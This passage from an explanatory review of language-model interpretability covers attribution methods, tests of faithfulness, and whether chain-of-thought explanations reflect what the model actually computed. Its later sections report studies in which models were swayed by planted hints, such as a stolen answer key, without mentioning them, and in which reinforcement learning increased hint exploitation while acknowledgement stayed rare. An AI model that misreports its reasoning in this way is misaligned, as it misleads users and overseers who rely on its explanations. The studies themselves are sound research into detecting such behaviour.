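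Mathematical proofs haven't settled which method to use. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties they consider desirable. Sundararajan and his colleagues made similar claims for Integrated Gradients. Others found counterexamples to those claims, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies. Such a proof shows which scores follow from the axioms, but a person who prefers other axioms will get other scores. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

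### The 2019 dispute over attention

Attention weights seemed to make other attribution methods unnecessary because the model already computes them, and they are positive and add up to one. Many researchers displayed them as highlights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether this was justified. They worked mainly with LSTMs that read a text in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word. The model then based its prediction on an average of these states, weighted by a single attention layer.

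They first compared the weights with other measures of importance. On film reviews from IMDb, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out, where 1 means the same order. In a simpler network, where each hidden state depended on only one word, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM's hidden states cause the lower correlation. The state at "waste" can carry information from the whole review, so a high weight there doesn't necessarily mean that the word "waste" mattered.

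They then changed only the weights in the model. Judging by the original weights, "waste" was largely responsible for the verdict on one negative review. Shuffling those weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave almost the same prediction, and found a set that gave "was" more weight than "waste". They found such alternatives for many texts. Patients' records that indicated diabetes were an exception, probably because the predictions for those records depend on a few telling words.

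Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first experiment convincing but not the second. Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could provide an explanation without providing the only one. They ran four tests of their own:

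- **Equal weights:** they trained models that had to weight all words equally. On two news-sorting tasks, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell by less than 0.01. Attention hardly matters there, so these tasks can't show whether it explains anything. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random seeds:** they retrained the same model from eight different starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a lot between runs, which makes the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.
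- **Borrowed weights:** they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simple network that looks at each word in isolation. On IMDb it scored 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary:** they trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked. On IMDb, one such model was as accurate as the original even though its weights were quite different. But weights from an adversary were poor guides for the simple network, whose score fell to 0.700.

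The borrowed weights show that attention picks out words that are informative about the label. As with a probe, this doesn't establish that the original model's prediction depended on those words. The trained adversary shows that models can make the same predictions with different attention weights, but it is a different model, and its weights may accurately describe its own computation. The shuffling experiment is more direct because it intervenes on the original model, although that model would never produce the shuffled weights. If shuffling the weights hardly changes the output for a text, a highlight based on them is misleading for that text. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves wrote that their results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

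*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) later considered only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance. In experiments with people, Akula and Zhu still found attention unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance. This result is about users rather than what the model computes.

A transformer has several attention heads in every layer, so it has no single set of attention weights to display. From the second layer on, the heads take as input hidden states that combine information from several words. Jain and Wallace raised the same concern about LSTMs. Attention patterns remain useful for forming hypotheses that researchers can test by patching individual heads.

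### When the model writes the text

A classifier has one output to explain, but most of the tokens a chatbot writes are both outputs and inputs for later tokens. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution score therefore means nothing until someone specifies the question it is meant to answer. Nguyen works for Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models, but states that the paper's views are not necessarily the company's.

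The main example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Suppose a user applies Integrated Gradients to find out which words led the model to produce "noir". If the method scores every earlier token, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which helps predict what kind of word comes next. If it scores only the prompt, most of the credit goes to "black", even though the model and the text are the same.

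Nguyen lists five choices that together fix the question:

- the number to explain, such as the logit or the probability of "noir"
- what stays fixed during the calculation, such as the words "Le chien est"
- the output to explain, which could be "noir" or the whole translation
- the process that generates the text, since some models write from left to right and others fill in a whole passage over several rounds
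- the features that can receive a score.

Nguyen measured how much these choices matter using 120 factual questions and the model OLMoE. When every earlier token could receive attribution, 29% of the total went to words the model had just written, 25% to the user's question, and 10% to the system prompt. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the one that marks the start of the text. Excluding the model's own words changed, on average, nearly half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens.

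Replacing the logit with its probability also reordered the prompt tokens, and the rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.62. Most users would never notice this choice because it is a software setting. The exact percentages come from a single attribution method and answers of up to 16 tokens, so they could be quite different for long answers.

Nguyen warns against the "self-attribution fallacy". If a model summarises a report and inserts a false date, a highlight map may assign most of the attribution to the preceding words of the summary and little to the report. The map shows only which tokens helped to predict the date at that step. It does not show that the report played no part, because a misleading sentence in the report could have shaped those preceding words.

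Restricting the scores to the prompt avoids the fallacy but doesn't recover this indirect influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces it by scoring how much each generated token depends on every earlier token, then multiplying the scores along each path. Suppose an answer gets 0.2 of its credit directly from prompt word A and 0.8 from an intermediate result, which in turn depends equally on prompt words A and B. Then A receives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and B receives 0.4, whereas B would receive 0 if only direct influence were counted.

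Walker and Ewetz's graph-based method improved measures of faithfulness by up to 40% on average on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. The method first sets negative scores to zero, so a word that made the answer less likely appears irrelevant. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction rather than a direct reading of the model's internal computation.

Nguyen's experiments also showed that Integrated Gradients can lose completeness on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many feedforward networks. As the calculation moves from the baseline to the input, the router switches networks and the output jumps, which the gradients don't capture. With 200 steps, the typical gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change. Keeping the router's choices fixed reduced the gap to 17%. The ranking of the tokens still beat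 a random ranking in most deletion tests, so a method can be useful even when it loses completeness.

### What complete scores cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that complete scores can be useless for some ordinary questions. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is the sum of two simpler models, its scores are the sums of their scores.

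Take a model with one input and a baseline of 0, where a user wants to know whether the output would rise if x increased slightly from 2. Here are two possible models:

Model A: f(x) = x

Model B: f(x) = 3x up to x = 1, and 4 − x after that

Models A and B both give 0 at the baseline and 2 at x = 2, so completeness forces the score of x to be 2 in both cases. Yet a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Because the scores are the same, no rule for interpreting them can distinguish the two models. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, since adding functions of the other inputs to A and B does not affect the score of x.

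The proof assumes that the baseline does not lie entirely within the small region around the input that the question is about, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that bend like model B. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption.

The general result concerns any rule that turns complete and linear scores into a yes-or-no answer about the model's behaviour near an input. In the worst case, the rate of correct "yes" answers and the rate of correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin. This limit applies to practical questions, such as when a rejected loan applicant asks whether a higher income would help, or a developer asks whether a model responds to something irrelevant, like a hospital's stamp on an X-ray.

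The theorem shows what could happen across a whole class of models. It doesn't measure how often Integrated Gradients misleads people about a particular language model, and the paper's experiments used tables and images, not text. Nguyen notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to OLMoE, where Integrated Gradients isn't complete. But the scores' failure to add up doesn't make them any more informative about small changes.

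The theorem still allows several ways to predict how a model responds to a change. If the model is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, so the scores do show how it responds. In other models, the plain gradient works for very small changes because it measures the slope at the input. For the same reason, it gave the input of Sundararajan and colleagues' flat function a score of zero.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether "are" depends on "keys" being plural, one can replace "keys" with "key" and see whether the model now prefers "is". An attribution relative to a blank baseline can't answer this, because it compares "keys" with no word at all. Leave-one-out already works this way, testing what happens when a word is removed. Questions about changing many words together require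 many more runs, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of words.

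## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Attribution methods can rank the words of the same input quite differently, so anyone who shows highlights to users needs to know which ranking matches what the model did. Rankings can't be checked directly against the model's hidden states, because reading reasons out of those states takes an interpretability method, which would itself need testing. *XAI-Units* (2025), which presents a benchmark for such methods, notes that without true attributions to compare against, most metrics give only a rough idea of how methods compare.

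Human judgement can't show which words a model relied on. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets in *ERASER* in which people marked the evidence for each label, such as the phrases that make a film review negative. Highlights that overlap with these marks are plausible, but the model may have used other words. Jacovi and Goldberg add in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a test should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. A faithful explanation of a mistake may reveal a bad reason, and a comparison with human marks would penalise the explanation for revealing it.

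Tests of faithfulness are indirect. Researchers predict how the model's output should change if the highlighted words matter, then alter the text and check whether the output changes that way.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures that are still in common use. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's answer when one removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those words:

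comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlights)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlights alone)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 that the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" is positive, and a method highlights "acting" and "superb". Without these words the probability is 0.35, and with only these words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both results favour the highlights, because the prediction depends on the two words and they are almost enough to produce it. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness but a low sufficiency score, which makes the names a little confusing.

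Both measures range from −1 to 1. Sufficiency would be negative here if dropping "The plot is thin" made the model more confident.

Highlighting the entire text would give a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so a comparison is fair only if every method highlights the same number of words. Most methods score every word, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off for which words count as highlighted. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of models with some attention layers removed, uses five cut-offs, from the top 10% of tokens to the top 50%.

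### Text the model has never seen

The main objection to these measures is that deleting words produces text unlike anything the model saw in training, such as "The plot is thin, but the is". When the probability falls to 0.35, part of the fall may come from the broken text rather than the missing evidence. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises the same problem for sufficiency tests, which usually remove most of the text, and notes that masking words instead of deleting them can also cause it.

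Comparing the result with random deletions helps somewhat, because random deletions also break the text. In Nguyen's experiments on OLMoE, removing words in the order given by Integrated Gradients beat random orders for 91% of the output tokens tested, and revealing words in that order, starting from an empty input, did so for 78%. But the comparison doesn't remove the problem, because losing "superb" may damage a sentence differently from losing "the".

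Hooker and colleagues proposed a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. It deletes the top-ranked features from the training examples, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on incomplete inputs, their unfamiliarity no longer distorts the result.

However, retraining produces a different model from the one the attribution was meant to explain. Suppose most negative reviews contain both "awful" and "dreadful", and the original model uses only "awful". After someone deletes "awful" everywhere, the new model can learn to use "dreadful" and do just as well. The test would then count against a ranking that was right about the original model. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since each attribution method needs its own new model.

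### Controlling how much text remains

A gentler approach is to remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) credits this idea to Zhao and Aletras, who proposed soft versions of both measures in 2023. In the version for generative models, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept in the sufficiency test and a 20% chance in the comprehensiveness test. Both tests replace the embeddings of removed words with zeros and give a relative score, where higher is better.

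Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these soft tests reward methods for giving high scores to many words. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, and beat all six established methods, probably because they kept more of the review.

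Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words. For example, the scores 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 would keep 25% of a four-word text on average. Their square roots, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, would keep 45% without changing the ranking. They repeated the tests with shares from 5% to 95% and averaged the results.

With this control, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models Huang and Chan tested. On comprehensiveness, though, random scores beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Real methods mostly showed an advantage only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because models need the surrounding context or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

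Their new method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but no method clearly led on sufficiency. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't resolve the original objection. They acknowledge that a text with some embeddings set to zero may still be unlike natural text.

### Training a model to handle missing words

If the problem is that models have never seen incomplete text, one solution is to train them on it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) is Guide Labs' own account of its product, the model Steerling-8B. The company also employs Nguyen.

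Steerling-8B is trained to predict tokens that have been replaced with a special mask token. The share replaced is random, anywhere from none to all of them. The mask token thus comes to mean that a position holds no information, and the model has seen many inputs with words replaced this way. An ordinary next-token model, by contrast, has no learned way to represent a missing word. Madsen and colleagues say that earlier work used the same approach in fine-tuning, and that they extend it to pretraining.

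They call this condition validity. They also require agreement, meaning that the attribution scores correctly predict how removing a word changes the output. Training on masks provides validity but doesn't guarantee agreement. A method could still give high scores to irrelevant words in Steerling-8B, although a removal test would now be a fair way to detect this. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that claims of being "inherently interpretable" should be verified with the same tests used for any other explanation.

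The way Madsen and colleagues compute input scores also has a problem. They use Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline, and describe the path from mask to word as consisting of states the model was trained on. Only the ends of the path fit that description, because a token in training is either masked or not, and the blends between the two are as artificial as in any other model. Masking a word and running the model again would avoid these blends.

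The approach doesn't seem to reduce performance much. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The approach doesn't help with models already trained only to predict the next token, unless somebody trains them further.

### Random weights as a sanity check

A more basic test is whether the highlights depend on what the model learned. As with probes and sparse autoencoders, researchers can check this with a model that has random weights. If that model gives nearly the same highlights for the same text, the highlights can't reflect what the trained model learned.

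Adebayo and colleagues popularised this check in 2018 with image classifiers, and found that some methods produced nearly the same picture after randomisation. Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks among the common problems of attribution methods. A program that always highlighted adjectives in a text would fail the check, but it would look convincing on film reviews. It might also score well on comprehensiveness, because adjectives often affect the verdict.

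Failing the check can rule a method out, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method is faithful, because scores that are mostly noise would also change with the weights.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses a related control to look for biases that come from the attribution method. The models in this experiment should have learned no link between the label and particular words or positions. If a method still consistently gives higher scores to words at the start of the text, for example, that bias probably comes from the method rather than the model. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are likely to be less informative here, because no particular word has much effect on the model's output.

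### When the tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can put two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. An invented example shows how. Suppose a model gives the review "An awful, dreadful film and not funny" a probability of 0.90 of being negative, and two methods each highlight one word:

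| Highlighted word | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "not" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

"Awful" is nearly enough on its own to produce the verdict, but removing it changes little because "dreadful" is still there. "Not" gives almost no evidence by itself, but without it the review would describe the film as funny. Highlighting "awful" therefore scores better on sufficiency, and highlighting "not" scores better on comprehensiveness. This disagreement doesn't mean that either test has failed.

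The same proof covers a third measure, infidelity, which checks the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. If two words have scores of 0.3 and 0.2, removing both should lower the output by 0.5. If the output falls by only 0.4, the squared error is 0.01.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because the general definition of faithfulness does not specify what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim or how to combine the results. They think the setting should guide these choices. Lenders in the United States, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. When Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons, they found that the legal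 setting justified some of its choices but left others open.

This seems right for the example in the table, but it doesn't excuse a test that reacts to broken text or to the number of words left, because those are measurement errors, not differences in the question. Even well-known mathematical properties are a poor guide to test results. In Nguyen's experiments, how far Integrated Gradients fell short of completeness correlated only weakly with how well its rankings did when he removed or revealed words (−0.26 and −0.22).

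### Questions with a known source

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) constructed cases in which they knew where the model's answer came from. They first asked the model a question, such as where the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters, without any supporting text, and recorded its answer from memory, "Newport". Then they added a false passage that placed the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answered "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should show this.

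They used four scenarios:

- **Conflicting:** one passage contradicts the model's memory.
- **Irrelevant:** one passage is about something else but contains a tempting wrong answer, such as a wrestling company with headquarters in Santiago.
- **Double-conflicting:** two passages contradict the model's memory with different answers, such as Ankara and Calgary.
- **Mixed:** one passage is irrelevant and the other is conflicting.

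The tests covered four collections of questions and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Three of the four attribution methods were standard: feature ablation (replacing one word at a time with a padding token), Integrated Gradients, and the attention weights of one head in the last layer. The study introduced the fourth, MechLight, which searches all layers for the attention head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, then displays that head's attention weights as highlights.

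The first two columns of results below show how much of the uncertainty about the source disappears once we know the five highest highlight scores. The last column is the average of 1 divided by the answer word's rank, so it would be 1 if the answer word always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. The first and last columns come from the conflicting scenario.

| Method | Passage or memory? | Which of two passages? | Finding the answer word |
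|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 |
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 9% | low | 0.310 |
| Attention | about 9% | low | 0.147 |

Sun and colleagues ranked MechLight first overall. Feature ablation came second at identifying the source, but its results varied widely between models and datasets. Integrated Gradients was nearly as good as MechLight at finding the answer word but revealed little about whether the model had used the passage. Even at its best, MechLight left about three quarters of the uncertainty unresolved.

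MechLight's results may also partly reflect the extra information it was given. It requires both candidate answers, and it uses one head when the model answered from the passage and another when it answered from memory. The highlights could therefore differ between the two groups partly because they come from different heads. A user who doesn't already know the answer's source couldn't apply the method in the same way.

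The usual measures do not reliably predict this ranking. On questions about capital cities with one conflicting passage, attention had the best comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency of the four methods for Qwen2.5-7B, while Integrated Gradients had the reverse. For the larger Pythia model, attention had the worst comprehensiveness. MechLight was not the best on either measure for either model. With two conflicting passages, it had the best sufficiency for both models but not the best comprehensiveness. Some of these differences were small.

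All four methods had trouble with long passages. In the two question collections with passages more than ten times as long as the others, the answer word often fell outside the top ten. When there were two long passages, feature ablation and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the later one, while the two attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier one. These biases remained when the researchers swapped the passages, so the content doesn't explain them. They could come from the methods or from the models, which may actually give more weight to some positions.

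Sun and colleagues also read 200 cases in which a model had copied its answer from the passage but the answer word was not among the five strongest highlights. The highlights often fell on words like "The", punctuation, names near the answer, or question words such as "What".

These may not all be errors. The experiment shows which passage the answer came from, but not which words in the prompt influenced it most. "What" and the name of the club may matter a great deal to the answer, and people expect the answer word to come first partly because of their own idea of what a good reason looks like. The evidence that an answer came from memory is also less certain than the evidence that it came from the passage. In the Newport example, the false passage mentions Newport, so a model that answers "Newport" could have copied it.

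The approach works only where researchers can force a conflict between sources. If a passage agrees with what the model already knows, researchers can't tell from the answer whether the model used the passage or its own knowledge. A long summary that combines several documents has no single source to check against, and Sun and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

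## Explanations that the model writes itself

A user can also ask a chatbot to explain its answer in words. The model writes this explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting tokens, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes the computation that produced the answer.

### Before the answer or after it

A model can answer a question and then write a rationale, or it can write a chain of thought and then answer. A rationale written after the answer can't have influenced it, but it can still be accurate if the same information in the model produces both. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that a rationale may also be inaccurate.

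A chain of thought can influence the answer because every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, and attention can carry an intermediate result from the chain to the answer. But the answer also depends directly on the prompt, and the chain may not mention everything that influenced it. Suppose the prompt mentions that a professor favours option B. This could make arguments for B slightly more likely at every step, and the resulting one-sided chain would then lead the model to choose B without ever mentioning the professor.

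### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' chains of thought omit factors that influence their answers. They added a bias to the prompt, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, and found that it shifted the models' answers but the chains of thought did not mention it.

Anthropic's 2025 study applied the idea, using six kinds of hint, to two reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In some experiments, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

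Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The five hints given in words produced 10,276 switches. Claude judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these switches, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained hardly any of the variation.

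The results depend heavily on who does the judging:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

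The second method accepts any chain that contains a keyword such as "professor" and uses the three models to judge only the rest. A chain that mentions the professor and then argues on other grounds would pass the keyword search, but Claude might not count it as an acknowledgement. That is probably why the professor's opinion rises from second-lowest with Claude as the judge to highest with the second method. With Claude as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference.

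Some switches may also have been accidental. Any change to a prompt can flip an uncertain answer, and about a third of such flips should land on the hinted option by chance. The hint's content did not cause those switches, so its absence from the chain of thought is not an omission. This would distort the first row most, because only 650 switches followed the reminder of an earlier answer, compared with 3,232 for the stolen key.

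A separate keyword search found traces of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, although short answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

### Omissions and false statements

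Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A chain of thought compresses a huge computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out.

They sampled many chains per question to see whether models omit the hint only some of the time. The chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for two Llama models. Even for Gemma, the single chain that a user normally reads may be unlikely to mention the hint. If every chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time. For two less conspicuous hints, sampling more chains made little difference in these models.

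Their second experiment is stronger. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and chain c, and let x′ and c′ be the prompt with the hint and the chain that the model writes after reading it:

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

For example, suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. If the researcher adds only the hint, the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. If she instead keeps the original prompt but swaps in the chain written under the hint's influence, the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains did not mention the hint.

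These chains therefore did affect the answers. But one-sided arguments for B would produce the same result, so this result doesn't rule out that the hint fixed the conclusion and the model then wrote a case for it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the professor is not a false statement. An explanation would be false if it said that his opinion played no part, or if it cited a calculation that had no bearing on the answer. The hint test can't detect such a calculation, because it checks only for the one cause that the researcher planted. Still, the professor's influence may be the most important thing to disclose to a reader who wants to know whether an answer rests on evidence or on somebody's authority.

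### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Other tests check whether the answer depends on the text of the chain. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In the first test, they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the answer matched the one given after the full chain, the remaining sentences had not affected it.

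In the second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. The model was evidently using the written reasoning to reach its answer.

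The first two columns of numbers below show the fraction of times the answer changed, averaged over different places in the chain.

| Questions | After cutting | After a mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
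| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied on its chain of thought most in algebra, where it did badly without one, and hardly at all on easy science questions. On logic questions, the chain affected the answers without making them much more accurate.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the model's chain of thought with rows of dots, which gave the model the same number of tokens to compute with but no content. Accuracy did not improve, so the extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of a chain of thought. Rewording the chain left accuracy about the same, so its exact wording probably did not encode useful hidden information. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning by these tests.

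The chain may be accurate even if the answer survives the cuts, because the model may have done the same reasoning internally and then written it down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites recent work that describes some reasoning as "performative", because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A changed answer doesn't prove that the chain is complete, since a chain that leaves out the professor can still determine the answer.

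### Comparing attributions for the answer and the explanation

Researchers can use attribution methods to test rationales, which can't affect the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) computed Shapley values for the words of a question twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and measured how similar the two sets of scores were. If the word "sails" in the question strongly influenced the answer, it should also strongly influence the explanation.

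Because Shapley values took more than four minutes per example, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients, on a much larger scale of about 428,000 explanations. The study sampled five rationales for each answer and compared how the words ranked in importance for the answer and for each rationale. With LIME, Llama 3.1 8B had an average rank correlation of 0.18 on one set of commonsense questions, ranging from 0.05 for the worst of the five rationales to 0.32 for the best. With Integrated Gradients, the average on the same questions was 0.42. Explanations were not noticeably more consistent for correct answers than for wrong ones.

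This test measures whether two outputs depend on the same words, which is different from faithfulness. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to choose B, and the model then writes a rationale that never mentions him. His opinion influenced both outputs, so the rationale could score well here and still fail the hint test. A low score can also mislead, because a long explanation may depend on words in the question that did not affect the one-letter answer.

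### Unlearning a step

Changing the text of a chain of thought leaves the model's weights intact, so the information that researchers removed may still be available from the weights. The model may also follow an inserted mistake instead of its own reasoning. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the weights instead.

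In one study, researchers split each chain of thought into sentences and tested one sentence at a time. For example, to test a sentence stating that tree roots can crack a pavement, they trained the model to give that sentence's content words a lower probability, with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs. The altered model then answered the question without writing a chain. If its answer changed, the researchers counted the sentence as faithful. They counted a whole chain as faithful if it had at least one faithful sentence.

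The procedure lowered the probability of the target sentences by 19–72% on average, while 95–99% of the answers to other questions stayed the same. Across four models and four sets of questions, between 22% and 71% of the chains passed. The test covered only questions that the original model answered the same way with and without a chain, because otherwise the two answers might come from different reasoning.

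Tutek and colleagues treat these figures as lower limits, because a chain may fail if the unlearning was incomplete or if the model could reach the answer another way. But the criterion is also lenient. Some sentences merely state the conclusion, such as "roots may break the concrete", and making them less probable could change the answer without revealing anything about the reasoning behind it. Long chains also have more chances to pass by accident.

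A pass shows that the model needs the information in a sentence even when it doesn't write the sentence down, but not that the model reasoned in the order the chain describes. People's ratings of how well each step supported the answer correlated only weakly with the test's results (0.15), so readers can't reliably pick out the important steps by how convincing they seem.

### How far the tests agree

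Many chains of thought fail one test and pass another. Zaman and Srivastava examined chains from Llama 3.2 3B that omitted the hint, and at least half of those they could test by unlearning passed that test. The language model they used to detect mentions of the hint made many errors, but the results were similar when they kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to score better on one faithfulness test at a time. Their framework, FaithMATE, samples several chains of thought per question, scores them with the chosen test and trains the model to favor the highest-scoring chain over the lowest-scoring one. If all the tests measured the same quality, training on one should improve scores on the others.

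The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two sets of questions and six measures. Four of the measures alter the model's chain of thought by cutting it short, adding a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with filler. Training a model to do well on one of these four raised its score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, or two thirds, whereas about half might be expected if the tests were unrelated. Training for the added-mistake test lowered the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because the added-mistake test rewards a model for changing its answer when the chain changes, while the rewording test rewards it for keeping the same answer.

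Training for the unlearning test raised the other measures more reliably, in 47 of 55 cases, and Sun and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer that test as a training target. They left out the hint test because its results depend on how one identifies an acknowledgement, and they don't claim to have shown that any of the measures is valid.

An example from Sun supports that caution. The model was asked which wheel would stop a car fastest, and the right answer was the one with dry brake pads. Before training, the model wrote that dry pads give the most friction, then chose wet pads. After training, it wrote that wet pads increase friction "because water acts as a bonding agent", and again chose wet pads. Its score on the cutting test rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The answer now follows from the reasoning, but the reasoning is false, and the test can't show whether the model wrote it to justify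 an answer it already favoured.

### Training models to explain themselves

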